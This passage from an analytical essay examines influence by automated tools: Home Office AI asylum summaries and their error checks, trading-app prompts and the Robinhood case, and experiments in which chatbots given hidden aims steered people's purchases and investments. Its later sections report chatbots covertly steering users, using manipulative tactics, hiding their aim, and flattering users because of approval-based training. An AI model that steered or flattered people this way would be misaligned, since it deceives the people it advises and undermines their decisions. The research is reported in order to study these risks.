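The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small trials run between May and December 2024. The ACS trial had two phases in the same two offices. In the larger phase, 60 officers received summaries and 15 did not. Over both phases, participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Officers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. In the APS trial, 50 officers with the tool spent 37 minutes less per case on country research than 30 officers without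 it. Participants recorded these times themselves, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available.

Technical specialists read every ACS summary before any officer saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then sampled decisions from both groups and found them similar in quality. But officers in the pilot never saw the rejected summaries, so this result is little evidence of how officers would decide without that check.

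Only 26 officers answered the ACS survey that the evaluators used. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The evaluators also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Among APS users, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately and 5% were not. Only 54% said they would keep using it.

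None of the 11 officers interviewed about ACS thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. They reasoned that the tool did not replace any stage of the process. Their answers are weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people cannot report an influence they did not notice, and a summary can affect how an officer reads a transcript without replacing the reading.

### Errors after the rollout

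Home Office experts checked 203 ACS summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22%) failed. The experts then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 (15% of the original sample) failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Open Rights Group compares both percentages with the pilot's 9%.

If the sample was random, even 15% is probably a real increase, since the margin of error is about five percentage points. But nobody outside the Home Office knows how the experts picked the summaries, and they may have used a different standard from the pilot's. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In a freedom of information reply quoted by Illingworth, the Home Office says a summary now fails if it does not help the reader get their bearings in the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual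 consistency. The experts also score relevance, including whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. An expert could still judge such a summary not useful, but the marking scheme allows an accurate, readable summary to pass even if it omits the fact on which the claim depends.

Open Rights Group also reports that the experts checked only 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not said how many summaries ACS produced, so this figure relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. The estimate may be too high, since only about 58,500 cases were awaiting an initial decision in October 2025. If ACS had produced 20,000 summaries, the experts would have checked 1%. The size of the sample matters more than its share of the total when estimating how often the tool goes wrong, but the share matters more to claimants because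 experts did not check the summaries for almost all of them.

APS has no comparable checks. In April 2026 the immigration minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament in a written answer (*Asylum*, 2026) that expert testing of APS was continuing. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped. Officers can report faulty ACS summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, but they won't report omissions they never notice.

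Claimants are the most likely to notice errors in the AI summary of their interview. They can correct the interview record but cannot see the summary, and Turley confirmed that the Home Office does not specifically tell them it has used AI on their claim. In a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026, lawyers concluded that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully by not following the government's own guidance on AI. They also warned that denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries could breach data protection law, though no court has ruled on either point.

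### The Home Office's reply and the inspector's position

According to Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". The spokesperson also said the department regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. Norris had already told Parliament that officers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document.

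Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This goes slightly too far, since someone who knows the outline of a story can read the details faster. But it would be surprising if officers could save a third of their time and still read every page as carefully as before.

Officers also have reasons to hurry. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), reports a survey of asylum officers. In it, 84% of respondents said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. Officers typically left the job after about 11 months. An officer who takes over a departed colleague's claim has only the documents, whereas the colleague who conducted the interview might have remembered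 something the summary omits.

Tuckett found that APS varied in "effectiveness and reliability". Of the 138 officers who gave an opinion on AI tools they had used, 72 agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant and 21 disagreed, though the question also covered tools other than APS. His inspectors finished before the national rollout of ACS, so they could not assess its use across the country.

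In October 2026 an Open Rights Group campaigner told WIRED that the inspectorate, ICIBI, had asked for more information about the tools. ICIBI said it knew of the concerns but could not confirm what it was considering for inspection. Its plan for 2026–27 includes no inspection of either tool.

### How an accurate summary can steer

Suppose a claimant gives this account at his interview. He ran a phone repair shop and owed money to a supplier. He attended two opposition meetings. In March the police held him overnight and released him without charge. In May a friend in the police warned him that his name was on an arrest list. Two weeks later he bribed an airport official and flew out on his own passport. A cousin in Leeds had offered him work.

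An officer might receive this summary:

> The claimant ran a phone repair shop and had debts. A cousin in Leeds had offered him work. He attended two opposition meetings, and police once held him overnight and released him without charge. He left on his own passport.

Or the officer might receive this one:

> A friend in the police warned the claimant that his name was on an arrest list. He left two weeks later, after bribing an airport official. He had attended two opposition meetings, and police had already held him overnight.

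Every sentence in both summaries is true. An officer who reads the first will probably picture a man looking for work. Its omission of the bribe is especially damaging, because someone who leaves openly on his own passport does not seem to be running from the police. The second summary makes the claim look stronger and omits the debts and the job offer, which the officer might have wanted to ask about.

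The order of facts can have a similar effect even if nothing is missing, because an early story can anchor an officer's judgment just as a number can. If the first summary ended with the arrest list and the bribe, the officer would learn about them after forming the impression that the applicant was an economic migrant, and might take them for embellishments.

An officer who then reads the whole transcript can find the missing facts, but they may be on page 31, with no reference to them in the summary. The omission can also affect the country research. An officer who thinks the case is about debt may never ask APS whether police in that country keep arrest lists or airport officials take bribes, and so may never see evidence that supports the claimant's story.

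### Experiments on summaries and the order of advice

AI summaries can err consistently in one direction. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes research in which Peters and Chin-Yee compared chatbots' summaries of scientific texts with summaries by people. The chatbots were nearly five times as likely to generalise too broadly, and telling them to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the rate of overgeneralised conclusions. In an asylum case, a similar error could turn "police in some districts protect opposition members" into "police protect opposition members". But Peters and Chin-Yee tested summaries of science, and did not measure what readers decided after reading them.

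The ACS pilot is closer to the question because real officers decided cases with and without summaries, but it was too small to detect a modest effect. If officers granted about half the claims, a difference of up to about 11 percentage points between groups of 334 and 95 cases could easily have been due to chance. The comparison could also miss a large effect if some summaries pushed officers towards granting claims and others towards refusing them, because these effects would cancel out in the average.

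Unlike the West Point cadets, who answered before they saw any advice, an officer can receive an ACS summary before the transcript, and so may never form an independent first judgment to compare with the final one. The Home Office could test whether the order matters by asking some officers to record a provisional view from the transcript before they open the summary. It could test whether the selection of facts matters by giving two groups of officers the same transcript with different accurate summaries, like the two above. If one group granted asylum more often, the difference between the summaries would be the likely reason.

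### Unnoticed influence without intent

Officers know that ACS summaries come from AI, and their managers require them to read the evidence too. But they can still reasonably assume that a summary includes the most important facts. When it doesn't, it may influence them without their noticing, especially if they are short of time. Such a summary exploits a weakness only in the loose sense that its influence depends on one, since nobody appears to have designed it to have that effect. There is also no evidence that the Home Office tailors summaries to particular officers.

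On the published evidence, the Home Office wanted to save time and did not intend to steer officers towards refusals or grants, or to hide any such steering. Nothing suggests that the language model had such an intention, if a language model can have one at all. Without that intent, the summaries are not manipulation on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account. Klenk's broader definition does not clearly cover them either, since the Home Office does not appear to have been pushing for a particular decision.

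The Home Office has still treated claimants badly. It knew from the pilot that specialists had to remove nearly one summary in ten, yet it introduced ACS nationally without having experts check each summary first. It also gives claimants no chance to point out what a summary omits. If a claimant loses because an officer overlooked the arrest list, their claim has not been properly considered, whether or not anyone intended the omission.

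### When the operator knows about a slant

No published figures show whether ACS summaries are slanted against claimants, because a failure rate does not measure whether the errors favour or harm them. If the Home Office found that the summaries regularly put reasons for doubting claimants first and left out the claimants' explanations, and it warned officers, it would no longer be hiding the influence. Officers might still struggle to correct for it.

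If officials knew about the slant and kept quiet, whether this was manipulation would depend on their reasons. Officials who put off a repair because it was expensive might be reckless without being manipulative, since they would know about the side effect but not intend it. But if they kept the slant because it produced more refusals, and said nothing so that officers would not correct for it, they would be using a hidden influence on purpose. This would be manipulation even if the slant had begun as an accident.

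If officials learned that the summaries were unbalanced but told officers they were balanced, they would be deceiving the officers and therefore manipulating them. This would be true even if the officials had left the fault in place only because of the cost of fixing it.

An investigator could compare how the department handled errors in each direction. If it corrected a slant towards grants within a week but left an equally simple slant towards refusals in place for a year, cost would not explain the difference. Internal messages could show when officials learned of each fault and what they told officers. The investigator could call this a manipulative practice without proving that the slant had changed any particular decision.

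## Trading apps that prompt investors to trade

The owner of a trading app often wants its users to trade, whereas the Home Office has shown no sign of wanting its asylum summaries to favour one decision. Users are free to trade with their own money, and some enjoy it, but a prompt that earns money for the firm may lose money for them.

### How a free trade earns money

Stockbrokers traditionally charged a commission on every trade. Many trading apps charge none, and some rely on payment for order flow instead. The app sends a user's order to a market maker, a firm that carries out trades, and the market maker pays the app's owner for the order. As the highest court in Massachusetts explained in *Robinhood Financial LLC v. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (2023), this arrangement ties a broker's revenue to the number of trades its customers make. It also arguably gives the broker a reason to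 choose the market maker that pays it most over the one that offers customers the best price.

An adviser who charges a yearly percentage of a client's savings earns more if the savings grow. A broker that relies on payment for order flow can earn as much from a bad purchase as from a good one, and it earns again when the customer regrets the purchase and sells.

Frequent trading tends to be bad for investors. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, cites research by Barber and Odean in which the people who traded most earned the lowest returns. Fees explain some of this, and frequent traders also have more chances to make common mistakes, such as selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. But Gathergood and colleagues say it is unclear how strong the link between frequent trading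 and low returns is on apps with low commissions. Free trading also has benefits. Robinhood, the American app at the centre of the Massachusetts case, says its model led other brokers to drop their commissions.

### The prompts and how they work

The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) regulates investment firms in the Canadian province. For a report on the design of trading apps, the OSC (2022) reviewed twelve platforms and the research on the techniques they used.

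Push notifications reach people who are not using the app. Users can request some of them, such as an alert when a share reaches a chosen price, but the firm chooses others. Gathergood and colleagues cite a study of Robinhood in which notifications about price changes of 5% raised trading by 25% immediately afterwards. The OSC cites another study in which leverage, which magnifies both gains and losses, was 19 percentage points higher in trades that followed a notification than in other trades.

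Points reward people for trading, whether or not the trade is sensible. A prize draw adds chance, and people tend to give too much weight to a small chance of a large prize. The OSC also warns that unpredictable rewards are habit-forming. One platform gave new users a choice of three virtual scratch cards, each hiding a free share.

Lists of popular or fast-moving shares save users from searching through thousands of companies. On one American platform, shares that had just entered the "Most Popular" list were five to seven times more likely to be bought in the following days. In one study that the OSC cites, the shares that investors crowded into each day did 4.7% worse than expected over the next 20 days. A study of two German banks found that prominent lists of "top movers" did not affect returns, but the customers studied were 45 on average and had nine years' experience.

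The evidence on celebratory animations is mixed. In a French laboratory experiment, bursts of confetti and encouraging messages did not make people take more risk. In another experiment, celebratory messages combined with achievement badges raised trading volume by 5.2%, but the badges may have caused the increase.

### The experiments in Ontario and the UK

In the OSC's 2022 experiment, 2,430 Canadians received $10,000 in pretend money to invest in six fictitious companies. They could trade without fees between the seven simulated weeks. The companies' prices followed those of real, volatile technology shares. Participants received about $1 for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance.

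The OSC randomly assigned 803 people to a plain version of the app (the control group), 811 to one that gave points for trading and 816 to one that listed the three most-traded shares. The points were almost worthless, since it took twelve trades to earn one cent, but the points group made 39% more trades than the control group, which averaged about 18. The list did not increase the number of trades, but the listed shares made up 50% of the value traded by people who saw it, compared with 44% in the control group. Neither feature changed how widely people spread their money or how much they had at the end.

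The 39% figure probably overstates how far points would lead people to act against their own interests. Trades in the simulation were free, so participants who made extra trades to collect points gave up little except time.

Gathergood and colleagues recruited 9,140 people in the UK, about half of whom used trading apps, and gave each of them 50p of real money, shown on screen as 10,000 experimental pounds. Participants divided it among nine investments, three each of low, medium and high risk. For the next five minutes they could trade, at a fee of 2% per trade, or earn a penny at a time by copying out short codes. Prices moved unpredictably around the same average growth rate, so the best strategy was to invest everything at the start and then stop trading.

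The control group used a plain app, and each of the other groups saw one additional feature:

- prices that flashed red or green as they changed
- notifications every 15 seconds about medium-risk and high-risk shares, which also appeared during the copying task
- a leaderboard of the traders with the highest returns
- points that improved people's chances of winning £10, with a 70% chance of receiving points for each purchase

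| Feature | Number of trades (13.6 on average in the control group) | Share of trades in the riskiest investments (36% in the control group) |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing prices | No significant change | No significant change |
| Push notifications | Up 11% | Up 3.5 percentage points |
| Leaderboard | No significant change | No significant change |
| Points and prize draw | Up 12% | Up 2 percentage points |

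None of the features made final portfolios riskier on average across all participants, but every feature except flashing prices did among those aged 18 to 34. Notifications and the prize draw increased women's trading more than men's. People with low financial literacy were more susceptible to flashing prices and the leaderboard. These group comparisons are less certain than the main results, because the researchers made many of them and did not adjust for the greater risk of chance findings.

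All four features drew people away from the copying task, on which they earned between 8% and 25% less. They did not consult the risk scores and past performance more often, and people who saw flashing prices consulted them less. Trading profits did not differ significantly between the groups, but five minutes of random price changes could easily have hidden the cost of one or two extra trades.

A second Ontario experiment, with 3,509 people, tested a social feed, figures on what other users were trading, an option to copy a successful trader, and a leaderboard. The OSC's *Gamification Revisited* reports that the share of trading in promoted stocks was 12% higher with the social feed and 18% higher with copy trading. The figures on other users had no such effect. The leaderboard reduced the number of trades by 14%, which surprised the researchers. A feature that seems likely to encourage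 trading may therefore reduce it, so firms and regulators need to test each one.

Data from real apps point in a similar direction to the experiments on points and notifications. *Playing the market*, an FCA paper, uses trading records from several platforms. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Review Exposes Concerns over Push Notifications and Prize Draws* reports its finding that apps with more of these features tend to have younger, poorer users who trade more and often earn lower returns. But people choose their own apps, and someone who wants to trade every day may prefer one with more notifications, so this does not show that the features caused the lower returns.

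### Massachusetts against Robinhood

In March 2020 Massachusetts adopted a rule requiring brokers who give investment advice to act as fiduciaries, which means putting the customer's interests first. They must make all reasonably practicable efforts to avoid conflicts of interest, and disclosing a conflict is not enough by itself. Later that year Secretary of the Commonwealth William Galvin, whose office regulates investment firms in the state, brought a case against Robinhood.

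Galvin alleged that Robinhood had targeted young, inexperienced people and encouraged them to trade frequently and take unsuitable risks. He also alleged that it had outages and carelessly approved customers to trade options, which are riskier than ordinary shares. He argued that features such as the "100 Most Popular" and "Top Movers" lists amounted to recommendations, and that the fiduciary rule therefore applied.

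The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), which settled the case, reports that for part of the period it covers, the median customer was about 31 and had $240 in the account, and about half had never invested before. Twenty-five customers who reported no experience made 125,790 trades, an average of about 5,000 each. The order does not show how many of these trades resulted from prompts.

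The app sent some customers a notification just after they put money into their accounts, telling them that choosing stocks was hard and suggesting they "get started by checking which stock prices are changing the most". Another notification suggested that customers who could not decide what to buy look at the most popular shares. The app showed confetti after a customer's first trade, although *Robinhood settles Massachusetts gamification case for $7.5 million* (Raymond, 2024) reports Galvin's allegation that it did so after every trade. New customers scratched a virtual lottery ticket to reveal a free share. People waiting for a debit card could move up the queue by tapping a picture of it up to 1,000 times a day.

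Robinhood replied that its customers directed their own trading and that it gave no advice or recommendations. The brokers' trade association, SIFMA (2021), supported Robinhood in a court brief, arguing that the fiduciary rule does not apply to brokers who let customers trade for themselves without recommending anything. This is true of the rule, but it assumes that Robinhood made no recommendations, which was the point in dispute. Beginners could reasonably take it as a suggestion when a firm asks whether they are having trouble choosing shares and then shows them some.

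Robinhood also sued to overturn the rule. A Superior Court judge struck it down in March 2022, holding that Galvin had no authority to make it. The state's Supreme Judicial Court reversed that decision in August 2023 and sent the case back. The court left open whether Robinhood had made recommendations, because the appeal concerned only the rule's validity.

The parties settled in January 2024, so the question remained unanswered. Robinhood paid $7.5 million, which also covered a data breach, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations about the app's features. The violations listed in the order are failures to observe "high standards of commercial honor" and to supervise staff properly, not breaches of the fiduciary rule. For Massachusetts customers, Robinhood had to:

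- stop using confetti, or other celebrations tied to how often people trade
- stop using features that mimic games of chance, and the tapping game
- stop sending general notifications that promote particular lists
- remove emojis from messages about a transaction
- explain that lists based on its own data do not directly reflect the wider market

It had already abandoned several of these features, including the confetti in March 2021.

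The two sides still described the case differently. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Robinhood Agrees to Pay $7.5 Million Fine, Make Sweeping Changes* (2024) says Robinhood used gamification to "attract and manipulate customers". InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who denied that any part of the app had ever been "gamified". The order states that it is not based on laws against manipulative conduct, but that sentence is in a passage meant to spare Robinhood further legal penalties, so it does not show that the app was free of manipulation in the philosophical sense.

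### Which prompts are manipulative

Users who get points for trading can see the scheme and work out that the firm wants them to trade. They may not know why, especially if trades are free and they have never heard of payment for order flow, and they may not notice how much the points affect them. But a rough understanding of the firm's aim is enough for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, so on their account the points are no more manipulative than Uber's log-off messages. That verdict would change if the firm told users that the points rewarded good investing.

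The scheme is still wrong if the firm expects the extra trades to leave its customers worse off, because it would be using their liking for rewards to earn money at their expense. Telling them about the order-flow payments would not change that. The UK's Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules for financial firms, covers such cases. The FCA expects firms to avoid "designing features which exploit the behavioural biases of consumers", whether or not the features are hidden. The OSC has recommended that regulators consider limiting rewards for trading. A firm could object that adults may trade for fun, as they may buy lottery tickets, which is a good reason to let them trade often but does not justify paying them to do it.

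Robinhood's scratch card is harder to judge because the consent order does not state what customers learned about the odds. Robinhood used it to advertise the chance of getting a share in Microsoft, Visa or Apple, although the probability was low. If Robinhood led customers to believe that these shares were likely prizes, it deceived them. If it stated the odds clearly, it was tempting them openly, which Susser and colleagues do not count as manipulation.

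Confetti is not hidden either, and its purpose is easy to guess. Noggle might object that it makes people feel they have achieved something when they have only bought a share. The feeling would be a mistake in his sense if it led them to trade again, but the experiments provide little evidence that confetti alone has much effect.

Most users would assume that a "top movers" list is there to inform them, and it does if it accurately shows which prices have changed most. They might also assume that the app displays the list because it helps people choose investments, but this assumption is less reliable. If the firm kept the list because tests showed that it increased trading, but presented it as guidance, it would be hiding the list's purpose. The disclosure that Massachusetts required would not correct this, because it tells users where the data come from but not why the list is on the home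 screen. According to Wealth Professional's *OSC asks*, Ontario's inspectors found that firms sometimes showed "top traded" and "trending now" lists without a clear explanation.

The notifications to new Robinhood customers are the strongest candidates for manipulation. Beginners who receive a tip on how to start choosing shares can normally assume that the sender thinks it will help them. A large recent price change is a poor reason to buy a share, but it is effective at getting people interested in trading. The messages directly addressed customers' uncertainty, and Robinhood sent them just after customers had deposited money. They therefore exploited a vulnerability and were targeted at least at a group.

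Whether the influence was hidden depends on what Robinhood intended. If it chose the messages because they produced trades, and expected beginners to mistake them for disinterested help, the practice was manipulative. If its staff thought the lists were a good introduction to investing, they were careless with inexperienced customers' money. The consent order includes no internal messages or test results that would settle this, so the charge of manipulation is plausible but unproven.

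### Warnings, pauses and badges that help investors

The same techniques can help investors. The OSC's *Ontario Securities Commission Publishes Research On Using Gamification To Improve Investor Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which over 4,000 Canadians invested a pretend $10,000 in eight stocks. Four features encouraged them to diversify, or spread their money to reduce risk: a live diversification score, personal goals, a leaderboard and badges. Each feature raised diversification by 3.5% to 4.5%.

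A badge for diversifying is as visible as a point for trading, and its purpose is as easy to guess, so neither is manipulative. The difference is that diversification usually serves the investor. A firm can still profit from the badge, because people who own one stock have to trade to own eight. That profit does not make the badge objectionable if the firm designed it to reduce customers' risk, but it is a reason to check whether customers who earn badges trade too much.

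Warnings can have much larger effects. In its 2022 report, the OSC describes an American automated investment service that shows customers the estimated tax before they withdraw money or change their investments. According to the company, customers who saw an estimate of $5 or more were 62% less likely to go through with a change of investments. An accurate estimate is not manipulative, because it gives customers a relevant fact when they need it. But a firm that charges a percentage of customers' savings also benefits when they don't withdraw. If it inflated the estimate to keep their money, it would be deceiving them.

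Trading apps can add friction by making investors pause before a risky trade. Members of an advisory committee to the US Securities and Exchange Commission have proposed delays and prompts to think about the long term. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) says such pauses should, in theory, counteract impulsive trading, but in 2022 it was still calling for evidence. It cites an experiment on a different subject, in which people became less willing to share false headlines after explaining how they knew whether the headlines were true.

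Suppose an app makes users wait thirty seconds before buying a highly leveraged product and tells them the wait gives them time to reconsider. Users know why they are waiting and can still buy the product, so the delay is not manipulative. It is also easier to justify than IPIC's reason menu, because it protects the person whose money is at risk. If the app instead displayed "Connecting to the market" during the wait, it would be manipulating users for their own good, like the friends who posted articles about calories. The honest message might persuade fewer people to cancel, but the firm could test that before deciding it needed a false one.

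## Chat advisers with a hidden aim

A push notification can suggest a trade, but a chat adviser can also ask what an investor is saving for, answer the investor's doubts and try another argument if one fails. Since 2024, researchers have run several experiments in which people took advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing an aim the researchers had chosen. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot may find its own ways of hiding its influence, or acquire an aim in training that nobody chose. These cases are a problem for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, which requires somebody to intend that the influence be hidden.

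### Harmful purchases and a choice of two products

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems with four possible solutions each, one good and three harmful. Some participants considered a purchase, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication. The researchers call these decisions "financial", though none involved investing. Other participants considered an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Participants rated the four options, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

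The researchers used three versions of the chatbot. They told the neutral version to give unbiased help. They told the manipulative version that it would score 100 points for moving the user towards a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third version had the same scoring, plus a list of psychological tactics.

In the purchase problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative chatbot, 59.6% with the one that also had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative version and 35.8% for the neutral one.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order.

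Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, even without established tactics. This conclusion is too strong. They gave every chatbot the user's personality traits and told even the simpler manipulative one to consider the vulnerabilities that go with those traits, so it had instructions to look for each user's weaknesses as well as a hidden objective.

The researchers did not ask participants whether they suspected an ulterior motive. In the purchase problems, 13.2% of those who used the simpler manipulative chatbot still mentioned signs of one, as did 28.9% of those whose chatbot had the list of tactics. The list seems to have made the chatbot's hidden aim easier to notice without making the chatbot change more decisions.

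In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) told a GPT-4 shopping assistant to find out what people wanted and subtly steer them towards one of two products without lying. They compared people steered towards one product with people steered towards the other, and didn't use a neutral assistant as a control. About 36% would have made a different hypothetical purchase if the assistant had steered them the other way.

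Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said they noticed the steering. The true share may be lower, because asking people whether a system influenced them can itself prompt them to say yes, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The steering also affected those who said they had noticed it, though less strongly. On the hidden-influence account, the assistant may not have manipulated the participants who noticed, but its instructions still describe a manipulative practice.

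### Gemini as an investment adviser

The experiments closest to investment advice come from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The 3,309 people in the finance studies believed they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided a hypothetical sum, such as £1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one, talked with the model, and then reconsidered the split.

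The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of moving money into one of the funds. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For others, they didn't tell it to use such tactics, and they instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A control group had no chatbot and read cards with arguments favouring one fund.

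| Outcome | Goal and tactics | Goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least half of their remaining money into the fund they already preferred | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Switched most of their money to the other fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Staked bonus money on their final choice | 62% | 60% | 52% |

These percentages are calculated from the participant counts in the paper. The first outcome covers people who already leaned towards the promoted fund or had no preference, and the second covers those who leaned the other way. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics made a statistically significant difference only to the first outcome.

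A model told not to deceive therefore influenced people almost as much as one told to manipulate them. But the study does not show how much of the effect came from manipulation. The cards were slanted too, so the study compares one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have helped people engage with the details of the funds. A comparison with a balanced chatbot would have shown how much the covert goal added. The results also varied by subject. On health supplements, the model given only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening an existing preference.

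The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in their studies of public policy. An automated judge found them in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a goal, so the model seems to have produced some tactics that nobody requested. These figures are rough, since the judge did well on clear examples but agreed with human reviewers on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. Using more tactics did not reliably make the model more persuasive, and people changed their beliefs less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt.

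The researchers didn't ask participants directly whether they had noticed the covert goal, but did ask them to rate their agreement with the statement that the chatbot's main priority was "helping me make the best decision for myself". In the finance studies, the average rating was 3.8 out of 5, whether or not the chatbot had been instructed to use tactics. Many participants evidently made the false assumption that the chatbot was mainly trying to help them, as people normally assume of an adviser.

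### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search engine, and the rest used a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
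|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Without the labels, only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing. Only putting sponsored books first had little effect, so the persuasion mattered much more than the order.

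The experiment also comes close to measuring how much control people lost. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could choose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been doing. Among those who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book then fell by about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues call this modest, but only about a third of participants had kept their book at first, so the drop means that a net of roughly one in seven of those keepers changed their minds.

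The researchers told the models to persuade people but did not tell them how. The models praised sponsored books, matched them to the reader's tastes, and added caveats to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. The caveats and flat descriptions most strongly predicted that people would choose a sponsored book. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that a chatbot can steer people largely by making the alternatives sound dull, with few false statements for anyone to catch.

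An officer could encounter the same technique in a tool that answers questions about conditions in a claimant's country. Suppose the tool gives a full paragraph on police who protect opposition members and half a line on the districts where they don't. The officer could reasonably assume that the space given to each point reflects the evidence.

The labels are a hard case for the hidden-influence account. Participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some books, which seems to give them the rough understanding that smokers have of cigarette warnings. Yet more than half still chose a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant. A label discloses that a book is being promoted, but not that the chatbot's doubts about a rival book serve the same purpose. A reader could still take those doubts for honest criticism, so some of the influence was still hidden.

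### Warnings that name the tactic

A more detailed warning may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, their screens tagged manipulative replies, and they could click to see the tactic and motive behind each one.

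People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. Even people who saw the warnings confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. They more often argued with what it had told them or asked for something more specific.

This experiment had no honest adviser for comparison, so any conversation on the subject might have produced some of the 15.3 points. The warnings also drew on the chatbot's record of the tactic it had planned for each reply, an advantage they would lack in ordinary use. When the researchers used software to identify tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human reviewers was rarely better than chance.

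Detecting a tactic also doesn't show whether it worked. *The Hidden Puppet Master* analysed 1,035 conversations between people and GPT-4o on questions that included "Should I start investing?" It applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Of the resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how much people's beliefs had changed, and only weakly.

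Most of these experiments involved hypothetical decisions or small sums, so the effects on someone's savings could be weaker. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, most of whom decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a participant who served as an adviser, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. The researchers had promised participants that the study involved no deception, so it did not test hidden aims, but the result is a reason to doubt that every conversation with an AI changes how people use real money.

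### Aims that come from training

A chatbot can acquire an aim that nobody wrote down. Developers often have people rate sample replies, build a model that predicts the raters' approval, and then train the chatbot to earn more of it. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can reward any method of winning approval, including manipulation. For example, a confident wrong answer may get a better rating than a hesitant correct one if the raters can't tell which is correct. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gives a similar warning about flattery.

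Suppose an investor tells a chatbot that she is about to put half her savings into one company. A reply that calls her plan bold and well researched will probably please her more than one about spreading her risk. The developer has no stake in whether she buys the shares. But if training rewarded replies that pleased people, the chatbot may still flatter her, and she will reasonably assume that the praise reflects the quality of her plan.

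Training data can also bias advice. Werner and colleagues note that a model trained mostly on material about certain products may steer people towards them, even if nobody intended it to.

The experiments give little evidence of how common such unplanned steering is. Sabour and colleagues' neutral chatbot may be an example, because people who used it for the purchase problems switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of cases. The researchers suggest that biases in the model may have contributed. But participants might also have changed their minds without any advice, and the study had no group that decided alone.

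### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They focus mainly on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it, so their analysis suits the flattering chatbot well.

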